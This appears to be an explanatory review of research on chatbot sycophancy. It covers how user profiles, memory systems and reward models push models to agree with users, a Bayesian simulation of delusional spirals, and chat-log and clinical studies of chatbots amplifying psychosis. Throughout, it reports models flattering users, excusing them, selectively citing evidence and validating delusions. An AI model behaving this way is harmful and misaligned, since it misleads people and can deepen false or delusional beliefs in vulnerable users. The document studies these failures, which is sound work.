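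Developers also use AI models in place of human judges, and these models can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning agreement. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 such qualities and, separately, on criteria for their opposites. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to produce it, but it was still growing when training stopped.

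### Training on one person's approval

If training a model on everyone's approval teaches it to agree, training it on one person's approval might teach it to agree more. The most relevant experiment is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which involved 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers in a study two years earlier. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the pooled ratings of everyone in that earlier study. A second copy also learned ten vectors for each person, which the software placed before that person's questions. Participants talked to both copies, the unmodified model and a model whose prompt described them, without knowing which was which.

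They liked the individually tuned model best. On a scale from 0 to 100 they rated it 5.8 points above the unmodified model, but they rated the pooled one 4.3 points above it, so the individual data was worth only about a point and a half. The prompted model came last, partly because it wrote shorter answers. (Kirk and colleagues used small models and simple prompts here, and think that prompting probably works better on the best models.)

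A grader model rated the two fine-tuned models half a point more sycophantic than the others on a scale from 1 to 10. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more points of approval from participants, after controlling for length and other traits. Concrete, tailored content was associated with a larger increase of 4.9 points, so participants weren't mainly rewarding flattery. Kirk and colleagues report one sycophancy figure for both fine-tuned models combined, so it doesn't show whether the individually tuned model flattered people more.

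The small benefit from individual tuning suggests that most people reward many of the same things in an answer. Agreement may well be one of them. People hold different views, but a model can find a user's views in its context without further training.

### What a user's data adds

Suppose people often ask a chatbot to explain a proposed wealth tax, and half of them support it. Supporters would give a sympathetic explanation an approval of 0.9 and opponents would give it 0.3, while both groups would give a balanced one 0.7. Without data about the user, the expected approval is 0.6 for the sympathetic explanation and 0.7 for the balanced one. If the user's data implies a probability q that they support the tax, the expected approval of the sympathetic explanation is 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), which exceeds 0.7 when q is above two-thirds. Stored data can therefore change which explanation gets the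 most approval, even though the facts about the tax are the same.

The numbers are invented, and models don't do this calculation, but it leads to two predictions. Perspective sycophancy should increase only when the model can infer the user's views. Agreement sycophancy should depend less on personal data, because nearly everyone likes to hear that they did nothing wrong, and a model can predict that without a user profile. The results of an experiment with real users fit the first prediction well but the second poorly.

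### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) recruited 38 students from 11 US colleges. For two weeks, the students put their usual chatbot questions, on topics such as coursework, budgeting, food and stress, to a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT 4.1 Mini. It kept each student's exchanges in a single continuous conversation. The average student asked 90 questions, and the average conversation was about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

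To test for sycophancy in advice, the researchers took ten posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was at fault. Readers had decided against the poster in all ten. The researchers rewrote the posts as questions that any student might ask, ending with some version of "Was I wrong?", and put them to five models. The models answered either with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

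| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The changes are regression estimates. Adding them to the starting rates suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in about 30% of cases with no information about them, and in about 75% with a profile. GPT 4.1 Mini already excused most users without a profile.

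The increases in sycophancy with full conversations are hard to attribute to what the models knew about the user. Jain and colleagues also gave the models synthetic conversations of the same length that contained nothing about any student. Sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Gemini's increase with the real conversations was 12 points, so the student's own words might explain the other 3. The figures for Llama are shaky because it produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, which the researchers had to exclude.

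The much larger rises with memory profiles need another explanation, since a profile is short. The profiles came with a prompt telling the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information. A model told to tailor its answer to someone may treat that as a request to take their side. A better understanding of the students does not seem to explain the rises. For the two models where the researchers could check, how accurately the model described a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it excused them.

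The political test results were closer to the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each had to explain one policy the US government could adopt on subjects such as immigration, taxes and abortion. Students saw two answers side by side in random order, one written with access to their conversations and one without, and rated how similar each was to their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. They also rated the accuracy of the model's guess at their politics. Access to the conversations did not by itself significantly change how similar the answers were to students' views (+0.18 for Claude, −0.04 for GPT). But the answers were closer to the views of students who rated the model's guess as very accurate than to those of students whose politics the model declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT. The guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students with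 Claude and 71% with GPT.

The sample was small, at 38 students. The researchers built the students' profiles with a simple published method because companies don't offer their own memory systems to outsiders for this kind of testing. An explanation that comes closer to the reader's views is also not necessarily excessive. GPT 4.1 Mini's generic answers already averaged 3.22 out of 4.

### Profiles that fit the question

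Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users, which let them separate some of these causes. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a doubtful claim, each from a particular persona, and tested them on 14 models by October 2026. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that persona just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A different persona's profile made little difference. A long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so irrelevant text does not always have the effect that Jain and colleagues saw.

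Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a rise in every model, but its size varied widely. It was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, an old and small model, and 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. When 32,000 tokens of other conversation came between the profile and the message, the average rise compared with no personalisation fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points. Real users also give fewer and vaguer signals than invented ones, so the researchers think their figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use.

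The way users asked affected inappropriate agreement more than their profiles did. With no personal data, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages in which the user seemed closed to criticism and 14% of those that invited it. That 20-point difference, which exists in any generic chatbot, is almost three times the average effect of a profile.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, report much larger effects, mainly because they measured something else. They tested 13 models with a profile of ten user attributes, with notes retrieved from earlier conversations, with both, and with neither. A judge model compared each answer with a general one and scored its resistance to drifting towards the user's preferences, where 100 meant no drift. A profile cut GPT-5.4's score from 76 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 49 to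 1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55 to 1. Retrieved notes alone had far less effect, with GPT-5.4 scoring 73 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 52. The score falls with any movement towards the user, even if the answer stays correct, so newer models can look nearly immune in one benchmark and badly affected in another.

When Wang and colleagues changed a profile so that the user favoured the opposite side, 94.8% of the answers also changed sides. To find out whether models were reacting to particular traits or simply to having a profile, the researchers re-ran 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers, using 20 different sets of personal data. Only 5.5% showed a bias specific to one profile, while 57.8% showed a general tendency. Plausibly, having almost any profile makes a model lean towards its user, and the opinions in the profile determine which way.

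A less obvious effect was that GPT-5.4 left out more useful advice when it had a person's profile. It mentioned 34% of the options that would have been useful to that person, compared with 87% when it had no information about them. The options it left out varied with attributes such as gender and age. Wang and colleagues tried having the model first reason about whether it needed the personal data. This largely stopped irrelevant mentions of the user, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score for that from 16 to 91. It helped less with sycophancy, where GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 20 to 48, compared with 99.5 when it had no personal data. It seems easier to stop a model from mentioning a user's profile than to stop it from favouring that user's views.

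### How memory can keep a mistake and lose the correction

In these experiments the profile was accurate, but the memory systems in real products write their own notes, and what they leave out can add to the problem. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer built a benchmark, MIST, to measure this. They started with 398 questions in science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas, all with known answers. For each one, a language model invented a plausible misconception, or a moral principle that could lead someone to approve of the wrong action. Two models then acted out a conversation in which a user expressed this view to an assistant. The researchers then asked a model the original question, giving it either the whole conversation or only a commercial memory system's notes on it.

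Their measure is the share of correct answers that the user's mistake overturns:

Sycophancy = P(y = y* | y⁰ = ŷ)

Here y⁰ is the model's answer with no context, ŷ is the correct answer, y is the model's answer when given the conversation or notes, and y* is the wrong answer that the user's view implies. If a model gets 180 questions right without context and then switches to the user's wrong answer on 45 of them, the rate is 45/180, or 25%. Dividing by the number it first got right excludes questions the model gets wrong even without context.

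In one example, a user says that 115 degrees is the realistic normal limit for bending a knee, and the assistant replies that this seems "a sensible maximum when prioritizing safety and comfort". The memory system then stores "User thinks 115° is the maximum range for knee flexion". The assistant's reply was already too agreeable, but it tied the figure to safety and comfort, which the stored note omits. When someone later asks for the normal range, the model picks 0–115 degrees instead of 0–135.

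The effect was largest on the moral questions. The table gives the sycophancy rate for each model with the full conversation and with three memory systems.

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
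| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The headline 25-fold increase comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and is so high largely because the model's starting rate was very low. But a rise of nearly 39 points is still large. The model saw the user's mistaken view in both cases, but with the full conversation it could also read the assistant's replies.

On science and medicine the rises were much smaller, for example from 6.1% to 10.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Mem0. These rates may also be somewhat too high. In a more detailed run with GPT-5.2 and Mem0, Bensal and colleagues report that the sycophancy rate was 6.9% but that the model abandoned only 5.1% of its correct answers. The first rate can't exceed the second under their definitions, because every switch to the user's wrong answer also counts as an abandoned correct answer. The direction still holds, because the abandonment rate was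 2.9% with the full conversation and 5.1% with Mem0.

The researchers varied the assistant's earlier replies to see what the notes were leaving out. When the assistant had criticised the user's moral view instead of supporting it, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. This suggests that Mem0 was recording the user's opinion and dropping the assistant's objection. When the user went on to admit the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, so it apparently kept corrections that came from the user.

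In Bensal and colleagues' results, sycophancy seems to depend more on what the system selects than on lossy compression, which they blame. When they replaced the notes with summaries of the conversation, sycophancy fell, and it didn't depend on how short the summaries were. The way the software presents the text also matters. Giving a model the complete conversation under the prompt normally used for memories produced a sycophancy rate of 21.4% on the moral questions, against 12.6% under a minimal prompt. This fits Jain and colleagues' suspicion that models agree partly because they are told to use personal information.

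When the user had been right, Mem0's notes corrected 87% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers to moral questions and 38% of its wrong answers to scientific ones. The moral figure rests on few cases, because the model got about 95% of those questions right without help. Still, the results suggest that the model follows its notes whether they are right or wrong, so deleting memory would also remove some useful corrections.

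The researchers propose two fixes, which they tested on GPT-5.2 with Mem0:

- Make the system extract notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's. This cut sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0% to 20.3%.
- Replace the notes with a prose summary of the whole conversation that keeps track of who said what. This cut it to 12.8%.

Neither fix made the model worse at remembering facts, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose from 73.6% to 75.2% with one fix and 75.7% with the other. A simple warning that memories might contain misconceptions did less (26.5%) and slightly harmed recall. Even the summary left the rate at twice the 6.1% that GPT-5.2 had with the full conversation. The summaries also cannot update themselves when a user's circumstances change, which is a serious gap in a product meant to last for years. These results describe the three memory services as of March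 2026, and their makers may have improved them since.

### Advisers and opponents

Personal data doesn't always make a model more compliant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) distinguishes affective alignment, which is warmth such as validating a user's feelings or putting things gently, from epistemic alignment, which is adopting the user's beliefs. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models the same prompts with and without a randomly generated persona, then used a judge model to pick which answer in each pair showed more of a given quality. If personalisation made no difference, the judge would pick the personalised answer half the time.

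On open questions about personal problems, the personalised answer was more validating in 66% of pairs and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 27%. The models used the persona to offer a different diagnosis, such as telling an anxious person that anxiety might be the real issue. This isn't agreement, though the diagnosis can be wrong or a stereotype.

In debates, by contrast, where a model defended a position and the user objected, the personalised answer was more open to the user's view in 73% of pairs. In tests on one of the models, demographic facts alone produced this effect, but irrelevant neutral text did not. Kelley and Riedl think that a model acting as an adviser treats personal information as material for a diagnosis, while one acting as a peer treats it as a reason to get along with the user. That is a reasonable guess, though being open to an objection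 isn't necessarily a fault, particularly when the researchers had assigned the model its position. In longer debates, a persona alone did not make the model change sides significantly more often, but objections based on personal experience did. On factual questions, personalisation added nothing to the effect of an ordinary challenge.

Kelley and Riedl also used posts from "Am I the Asshole", and their result on these seems to conflict with that of Jain and colleagues. Personalised answers were warmer but no more likely to excuse the user. The two studies used different models and scoring. Kelley and Riedl also gave no instructions on how to use the persona, whereas the memory profiles that raised sycophancy so sharply came with a prompt to personalise. A cheap experiment could settle how much of the effect that prompt causes, by giving the same models the same profiles with and without it.

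### When agreement is legitimate

Much of the behaviour these studies measure would be welcome in some contexts. Users who say they are beginners want a simpler answer, and grieving users want a gentler one. In the MIT News article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Shomik Jain points out that there are "many ways to personalize models without making them overly agreeable".

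One way to draw the line is to divide the user's data u into facts about their situation, f, and their opinions, o. If the right answer to a question doesn't depend on what the user thinks, then changing their opinion should leave the answer alone:

p(y|x,f,o) = p(y|x,f,o′), for any other opinion o′.

Wang and colleagues' reversal test comes close to checking this. In the earlier example of the woman thinking of leaving her job, her six months of savings belong to f and should change the advice. Her belief that she is too loyal belongs to o. If the chatbot would have called her too impatient had she described herself that way, its diagnosis only repeated her own opinion.

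This rule applies to the substance of an answer, and tone can reasonably vary more. A chatbot can tell one user bluntly and another gently that a business plan will lose money. But Kelley and Riedl warn that people may mistake warmth and hedging for agreement even when a careful reading would show none, so a gentle correction has failed if the user doesn't notice it.

Questions of value are harder because the user's opinion can be part of what makes an answer right. A vegetarian who asks what to cook should get a vegetarian recipe, and a religious user who asks how to observe a fast shouldn't have to defend the practice first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore put claims based on faith or values in a separate category, which a model should engage with respectfully without endorsing or challenging. The moral half of MIST is open to an objection on these grounds. If a user has said they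 put loyalty before honesty, a model that later answers a dilemma in that spirit might be applying the user's values, as it would with a recipe. This may partly explain why memory affected answers to moral questions so much more than answers to scientific ones. But someone who asks which action is right, rather than which one suits their principles, should get an answer that doesn't depend on their profile.

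A single message can also contain one claim that deserves agreement and another that doesn't. In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems, so the tenant plans to destroy the landlord's ratings by posting fake reviews from several accounts. A good answer expresses sympathy for the tenant's justified anger, but argues against the fake reviews and suggests one honest, documented review instead. In a sycophantic answer, sympathy for the anger becomes support for the plan.

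Finally, the rule has to allow for the fact that a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. A user who reports that their knee hurts when it bends past 115 degrees is the best source a chatbot has on that knee, though the report is almost no evidence of how far a normal knee bends.

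## How agreement between user and model can reinforce itself

Most experiments on sycophancy measure one answer at a time. In ordinary use, people reply to the answer, and their reply depends partly on what it said. Suppose the woman who is thinking of leaving her job writes that her manager may be taking credit for her work. The chatbot replies that this sounds like a pattern and that many managers do it. She is now fairly sure, and in her next message she says that her manager steals her ideas. The chatbot accepts this stronger claim and suggests that the manager feels threatened by her. By the tenth exchange they may be discussing how to expose the manager, although nothing new has happened at the office and everything the chatbot knows about it came from her.

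Agreement between a user and a model can form a feedback loop. The user states a view, the model confirms it, and the user becomes more confident, so their next message makes a stronger claim for the model to confirm. The loop works the same way whether the view is true or false. When the view is false and the conversation keeps raising the user's confidence in it, the result is a delusional spiral.

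Two cases from 2025 made such spirals widely known. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind to escape. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice, and he cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) recount both cases from press reports in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, and add that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of flattering them but kept spiralling.

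To test whether people spiral because they are gullible or reason badly, Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who makes no errors of reasoning.

### A user who reasons perfectly

The model concerns a single fact H, which is either 0 or 1. In their example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 means that they are dangerous. The truth is H = 1, but the user starts at 50% for each. Every round of conversation has four steps:

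1. The user voices an opinion, H*. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of her messages.
2. The chatbot privately looks at k pieces of evidence, each of which points towards 0 or 1.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it acts sycophantically and reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make it up. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
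4. The user revises her belief using Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability on new evidence.

The chatbot only validates each message as it comes, without trying to convince the user of anything. Any spiral emerges from the exchange.

In the simulations, k was 2 and each piece of evidence had a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. If vaccines were dangerous, each piece would have had only a 40% chance of pointing towards "safe". Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. They chose these numbers arbitrarily, but report that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on them.

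The first version of the user is naive, in the sense that she takes the chatbot to be impartial. When it reports a piece of evidence that vaccines are dangerous, she reasons that such evidence turns up with probability 3/5 if they are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Her odds on "dangerous" are therefore multiplied by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. A piece of evidence on the other side divides them by 1.5. What matters is the net number of confirmations, meaning those for the false belief minus those against it:

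| Net confirmations of the false belief | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 8 | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| 11 | 86 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

The user goes from complete uncertainty past the 99% confidence threshold once the chatbot has given her twelve more confirmations than disconfirmations. Each confirmation is only weak evidence, and she weighs each one correctly given what she assumes about the chatbot.

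An impartial chatbot seldom produces such a run. It reports evidence for the truth 60% of the time, so the chance that reports for the false side ever lead by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Spirals become more frequent as π rises. The increase is statistically significant at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of all conversations end in a catastrophic spiral. When π = 1, the chatbot's reports contain no information about vaccines, so the user ends up sure of whichever view she expressed early on.

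The reason is visible in the chance that the next report supports the falsehood. If b is her current confidence in it, that chance is

πb + 0.4(1 − π).

With π = 0.5, this comes to 0.2 + 0.5b. While she is undecided, the chance is 45%, so the evidence still leans slightly towards the truth. At 60% confidence in the false belief, which she reaches after a single net confirmation, the chance is 50%. Above that, most of what she hears supports the false belief, and hearing it makes her voice the belief more often. With π = 0.2, she would have to reach 90% confidence first, which takes about six net confirmations, so mild sycophancy does less damage.

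Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes false claims at random, instead of adjusting them to the user's beliefs as the sycophantic chatbot does. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every level of π. The chance that its next report supports the falsehood never exceeds one half, however confident the user becomes, so there is no tipping point.

As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models were sycophantic between 50% and 70% of the time. That estimate is now old, and the benchmarks in the last section showed that models differ too widely for a single value of π to describe them.

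### Why truthfulness and warnings only partly help

In the next set of simulations, the sycophantic chatbot could report only true evidence, though it still chose which piece to report. This restriction made spirals rarer, but their rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

The chatbot can do this because some of the true facts about a question usually point to the wrong answer. A new study may find no link between vaccines and autism on the same day that a newspaper reports a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. Both reports are true. If the user is worried about vaccines, a sycophantic chatbot mentions the allergic reaction.

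A real chatbot can probably find evidence for a false belief more often than the chatbot in the model can. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one supports the false belief 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a random pick. With ten pieces, at least one does so more than 99% of the time. A chatbot that searches the web has far more than ten, so requiring it to cite real sources constrains it very little when the evidence is mixed.

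Another remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues gave their user full knowledge of how the chatbot chooses its answers, except for how often it flatters (π), which she had to infer along with H. If the chatbot nearly always agrees with her, she notices and discounts what it reports. Warning her worked much better than restricting the chatbot to the truth, but spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. They declined from 0.6 upwards, because flattery that frequent is easy to detect. A chatbot that flatters a third of the time is still informative the other two-thirds, so a rational user must continue to give its reports some weight.

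Oddly, when the remedies were combined, a warned user was more likely to spiral with a sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements than with one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truth is harder to detect. Invented evidence always supports the user's view, while true evidence sometimes doesn't, so the truthful chatbot looks more independent than it is. They compare the user to a judge who knows exactly how a prosecutor selects evidence but still convicts more often than if the evidence were neutral.

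The warned user is in much less danger than the naive one, which the paper's title somewhat obscures. If a user's picture of the chatbot is correct, evidence strong enough to multiply her odds on a falsehood by 99 can turn up at most one time in 99. So the warned user's risk, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible, can't exceed about 1%, while the naive user's risk goes up to 50%. Most of the danger in the model comes from a false assumption about the chatbot. That makes warnings look more valuable than "neither remedy works" would suggest, provided that people act on them, which Torres and Brooks apparently did not. As Chandra and colleagues point out, even a very small extra risk affects many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

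### What the model assumes about people

The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, whereas a real user can also ask a doctor or a friend. She treats the twelfth report as new evidence even if it is much like the first. The model also leaves out the loneliness, lost sleep and pleasure of feeling understood that real conversations involve.

Chandra and colleagues describe their rational user as an upper limit on how robust real people could be. This is doubtful for the naive version of that user, because someone who reasons badly but gives little weight to a chatbot's responses would be safer than someone who reasons perfectly and trusts them.

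An undecided user needs 12 net confirmations, but one who starts out giving a belief a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true needs 29. She would also express that belief in only about one message in a thousand, and a sycophantic chatbot would confirm the truth in all the others. The model therefore fits questions on which a person is torn, such as whether a manager is acting in bad faith, better than it fits the idea that the universe is fake. A conversation presumably has to lead a user to a belief like that through many smaller claims, each fairly plausible given the one before.

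An experiment with real people suggests that the two halves of the loop differ a lot in strength. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 Americans each consider one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement opposing their view. Others debated GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side, for at least ten minutes. For one of the two debating groups, the prompt also included the participant's demographics, a one-sentence self-portrait and their stated opinions.

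| Group | Average change in the person's opinion (5-point scale) | Average change in the model's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | none |
| Debated the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Debating a chatbot had no statistically significant advantage over reading a statement in changing people's minds. Instead, the model shifted its position, usually to somewhere near the middle. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but greatly underestimated by how much. They could therefore believe that their argument had withstood a serious challenge, when the model had simply moved towards their view.

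Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the changes on both sides, but their numbers support this only weakly. Going by the reported averages and spreads, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the two chatbots (1.48 against 1.19) roughly one time in ten, and could easily produce the much smaller difference between the two groups of people.

The study is good evidence that a model moves towards its user. It doesn't show how far a user moves when the model agrees from the start, and a spiral requires that movement. According to a case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, earlier work found that sycophantic chatbots can make people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. People may be open to influence from a chatbot that agrees with them even if they resist one that argues.

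### Nineteen people's chat logs

In the psychiatric condition *folie à deux*, or shared psychosis, one person forms a false belief and someone close to them adopts and reinforces it. Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues have proposed that a vulnerable user and a chatbot can form such a pair. In their account, the user introduces a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced, and the delusion grows more elaborate with each cycle.

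*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in chat logs containing 390,447 messages, collected from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most of them came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Ten had mainly used GPT-4o and one GPT-5, while the model was unknown for the other eight. Many believed that the chatbot was sentient, or that they had made it so, and many held pseudoscientific theories mixed with mysticism.

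A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, which the researchers defined as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion, nearly twice the users' 15.3%.

Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds that later messages would be delusional too. They separated four paths of influence: from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the user, and from each to their own later messages. On each path, a delusional message adds to a running total, z, which decays exponentially. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a message's influence to halve. The model multiplies z by a strength, β, and adds the result to the log-odds of a delusional message. (Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

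| Path | Strength β | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) | Messages with odds raised at least 7.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 25.8% |

Users had a powerful effect on the chatbot, but it faded almost immediately, and after about two turns it was weaker than the chatbot's effect on the user. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest overall. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional, and for about a quarter of the chatbot's messages it multiplied them by at least 7.4. For a typical participant, a 7.4-fold increase in the odds would raise the chance of a delusional message from a baseline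 of 7% to about 36%.

This makes sense because a chatbot's earlier messages stay in its context. If it has already told someone that their theory is revolutionary, the most consistent next message treats the theory as revolutionary. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot lacks this tendency because each of its reports depends only on the user's latest opinion and that round's evidence. Their model therefore leaves out what may be the most important path, in which a chatbot could keep a delusion going by staying consistent with its own earlier messages, even after it stopped flattering the user.

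The phrase "influence on itself" can be misleading, however. The strength and half-life for the chatbot's own messages are only slightly higher than those for the user's. The accumulated influence is almost three times as large mainly because the chatbot in these logs produced delusional messages more often, so their effects added up.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions

Mehta and colleagues compared their full model with one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. The full model fitted the logs significantly better, which they present as the first quantitative support for a two-way loop. But with nearly 400,000 messages, even a slight influence would produce a significant result. The method shows that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's later messages better than the user's earlier messages do alone, but it can't show that the influence was causal. A developing manic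 episode could produce the same pattern if it shaped what the user wrote over several days and the chatbot's messages shifted in the same way slightly earlier or later.

The labels may also exaggerate the dependence between messages. The labelling model was given the three preceding messages along with each message it judged, so a delusional passage may have influenced how it judged the messages that followed. About a third of the user messages it marked as delusional were false positives when compared with human ratings. A user who types only "go on" would probably not receive the label, so some of the persistence attributed to the chatbot may come from users who kept asking for more.

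All 19 people who donated chat logs had been through a severe episode, and most belonged to a group for people who blame chatbots for harm. The sample includes no users whose chatbots agreed with them just as warmly but who lost interest after a week. It can therefore show how spirals unfold, but not how often agreement leads to one. An experiment would settle the matter, but Mehta and colleagues rightly say that deliberately inducing delusions would be unethical.

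A more basic objection is that technology can supply the content of a delusion without causing the psychosis. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have incorporated the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century, and more recent patients have believed that websites or satellites were controlling them. On this view, Torres might have come to believe in some other false universe even if he had never used a chatbot.

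The best clinical evidence supports part of this objection. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened a psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, as one would expect if technology merely supplies the theme of a delusion.

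Among the 28 whose use had made things worse, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 and had been the object of the delusion in six. It seemed to have triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Yet 17 of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of the patients who had delusions about AI alone. Both results would make sense if chatbots mostly affect people whose illness is just beginning. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that early psychosis is confusing and that such patients are "hungry for answers". A chatbot that always has an answer could be especially harmful at that point. But people who are looking for answers may also use chatbots more, so the illness could be causing the conversations.

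*You're Not Crazy*, a case report by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), described new-onset psychosis in a chatbot user, but a single case can't show whether the psychosis would have developed without the chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the proposed mechanisms, concludes that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion.

Even so, the comparison with satellites is limited, because a chatbot answers when a frightened person asks whether it is watching them. Mehta and colleagues point out that odd beliefs are fairly common in the general population, and that a delusion's clinical seriousness depends mostly on how convinced, preoccupied and distressed the person is. A chatbot that discusses the belief for hours could plausibly make the person more convinced and preoccupied, even if it didn't create the belief. Current evidence best fits the claim that chatbots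 amplify delusions in vulnerable people. There is much less evidence that they often cause delusions in healthy people.

Agreement may not be necessary either. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, about half of them from relatives, partners and other observers. The researchers identified delusions in 102 accounts and found that the chatbot had validated the belief in 50 of them. It may also have done so in some of the other 52 without anyone mentioning it. About a third of all accounts reported earlier mental illness, but only 6% reported earlier psychosis.

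### How common such episodes are

None of the published figures measures how many people have become deluded, or more deluded, because a chatbot agreed with them.

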